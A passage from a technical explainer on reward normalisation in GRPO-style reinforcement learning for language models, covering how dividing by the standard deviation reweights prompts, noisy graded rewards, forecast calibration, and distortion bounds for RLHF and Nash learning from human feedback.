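Dividing by the standard deviation raises the weight of a prompt with one pass from 44% to 66% of the weight of an evenly split prompt. In large groups, GRPO maximises the sum of 2 arcsin √*p* over the prompts, where *p* is each prompt's pass rate, instead of the sum of the pass rates. An extra percentage point of pass rate therefore counts about 2.3 times as much at 5% or 95% as it does at 50%. In the earlier example, model 1 has the higher average pass rate, but model 2 scores higher on GRPO's objective, with 2.28 against 2.22.

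These weights depend on how often the current model succeeds, not on how important success is. Bay and Yearick calculate that, on a set of about 215,000 maths problems, very easy and very hard problems provide 13.9% of the training signal without dividing and 24.7% with it. With groups of eight, 44% of groups would be all correct or all incorrect and so provide no signal. A prompt with a 5% pass rate would provide no signal about two-thirds of the time, however important it was.

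Normalising also removes weights a developer has applied to the rewards. If a pass on a medical prompt earns 100 instead of 1, the average and the standard deviation also become 100 times larger, and the advantages stay the same. To keep the weight, the developer has to apply it after normalising.

With three classes, normalising can discard the value of the middle one too. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two responses per prompt, normalising keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. Suppose a model is learning to choose between A (fair for certain) and B (good with probability 0.7, otherwise bad). When it samples one of each, B gets the higher reward 70% of the time, so training favours B whatever the value of fair (*x*), as the probability-of-winning rule does. Without the division, the average difference is 0.7 − *x*,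 and training favours the action with the higher average reward.

Dividing can still be useful in training. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO made progress on the hardest prompts where Dr. GRPO stalled. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found little difference between the two methods when training a model with 1 billion parameters on school maths problems. After 80 steps, two Dr. GRPO runs reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy and standard GRPO reached 52.6%, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. Accuracy counts every problem equally, so this test can't show whether the weights match the problems' importance.

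### Graded scores

For tasks without a definite right answer, developers often have another language model grade each response, for example from 1 to 10 according to a rubric. Using these grades as rewards assumes that they are equally spaced, unless the developer assigns them other values. It also relies on the grader being consistent. In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) took eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts and had a model score each response 16 times. On a scale where 1 means that repeated scores always rank the responses the same way, the median agreement was 0.614, below the 0.9 they consider consistent enough for training.

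Their method splits the grades into pass marks, such as "at least 2" and "at least 3". It normalises each pass mark separately and adds up the resulting advantages, so that one erratic grade does less damage. The dominance theorem uses the same decomposition, but here the normalisation also changes the class values. In the basic version, the step up to a class is worth 1 divided by the standard deviation at that pass mark. If four of eight responses are at least fair and one is good, the steps are 2 and 3.02, so *x* is about 0.40. If training raises those counts to seven and four, *x* rises to 0.60, so the trade-off changes although nobody's preferences have changed.

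Patel and colleagues tested two versions that give more weight to pass marks near the model's current level. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the better version averaged 0.481 across three benchmarks, compared with 0.469 for GRPO. The gain could come from handling noise better, so it isn't evidence that the changing values are right.

*GOPO* (2026) goes further and uses only the ranks of the responses within each prompt. The paper argues that reward models learn from comparisons, so the order of their scores is more reliable than the distances between them. It reports faster learning and better results than GRPO across several tasks and model sizes. But much of the evidence consists of win rates, which don't measure how much better one response is than another. The paper also finds that ranking usually makes the updates larger, which may explain some of the faster learning.

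Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can do more harm when the rewards are graded scores than when they are pass-or-fail. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) points out that when responses are about equally good, most of the variation in their scores is noise, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies it. Removing the division improved results with noisy graded rewards but made little difference with pass-or-fail maths rewards.

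*CoRPO* (2025) describes another problem, in which GRPO reinforces a wrong answer because it scores above the group's average. Suppose seven responses score −1 and an eighth, also wrong, scores −0.5. After normalisation, the eighth has an advantage of 2.65, the same as the only correct response in the earlier group. Favouring the least bad response raises the average score, so it isn't always a mistake, but GRPO reinforces this slightly better failure as strongly as it would a group's only success.

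Normalisation can distort numbers while leaving their order intact, as it does in forecasting. A *proper scoring rule* rewards a forecast so that the average reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probability. The Brier score, for example, subtracts the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not). *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that GRPO breaks this property because it divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which depends on the outcome.

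Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's forecasts cluster around 0.8. Their squared errors vary about four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives four times as much relative weight to cases where the event happens. This raises the forecast that training favours from 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) to 0.94 (16 to 1), and it keeps rising as the model's forecasts move towards it. *AlphaBet* (2026) tested this with two proper scoring rules. Under both, normalising made the forecasts too extreme and worsened their scores, but the model picked the right outcome about as often.

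### Many raters and distortion

The missing weights discussed so far are one developer's priorities across prompts. RLHF also combines the judgements of many people, who may disagree about the same prompt. To maximise their average utility, a developer needs to know how strongly each person prefers one response to another.

*Distortion* measures how much average utility a method can lose by relying on comparisons. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half of the best achievable average. Zhao and colleagues' factor is the same measure, with prompts in place of voters.

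In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that their comparisons follow a Bradley-Terry model. The model multiplies differences in utility by β, so a higher β means fewer mistakes.

For example, one person in five values response *a* at 1 and *b* at 0, while the others value *b* at 0.1 and *a* at 0. If β is 5, people in the minority choose *a* 99.3% of the time, and people in the majority choose it 37.8% of the time. Overall, *a* wins

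0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 = 50.1%

of comparisons, almost exactly half. But its average utility is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for *b*, so choosing *b* gives a ratio of 2.5. Exchanging the roles of *a* and *b* would also produce an almost even split, so the win rate can't show which is better. With two responses, picking one at random limits the ratio to about 1.4. If there are many responses like *b* and only one like *a*, a random pick will almost always miss *a*.

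Gölz and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that, with one comparison per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This limit comes from the shape of the choice curve. When β is 5, the choice rate changes by 1.25 per unit of utility for very small differences in utility, but by only 0.493 for a full difference of 1. Weak preferences can therefore count up to 1.25/0.493 = 2.53 times too much relative to strong ones.

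*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the limit. It looks for a mixture of responses that wins at least half the time, on average, against every other mixture that training could produce, including the one with the highest average utility. The method therefore applies the distorted choice curve only once. RLHF instead scores each response against typical alternatives, and the proof of its upper bound applies the curve twice.

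| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee, achieved by Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable answers make the worst case worse, because people's mistakes show how strongly they feel. The upper bound on RLHF's distortion may be too high, but for large β the distortion is at least about β, twice the best possible guarantee. These figures leave out the usual constraint that the model stay close to its starting point. With that constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, while the bound for Nash learning stays the same.

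These results depend on a common scale for everyone's utilities. If some people care much more than others, limiting everyone's utilities to the range from 0 to 1 hides that difference, as does dividing each labeller's payments by their standard deviation. Low distortion for the whole population also does not guarantee a good result for every group in it.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the model respond differently to users according to what it knows about them. Their method achieves the same bound for every group on a list chosen in advance, even if the groups overlap. The distortion for a group approaches 1 when almost all its members share a favourite response that the model is free to give. In a test that simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off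 group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

Asking each person more than one question could also reduce the loss. Halpern and colleagues explain that a single comparison per person can't distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, because both produce a 50% win rate. Two comparisons per person can distinguish them, because people with strong preferences answer related questions consistently, while indifferent people answer at random. Under further assumptions about how utilities depend on a response's features, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences.
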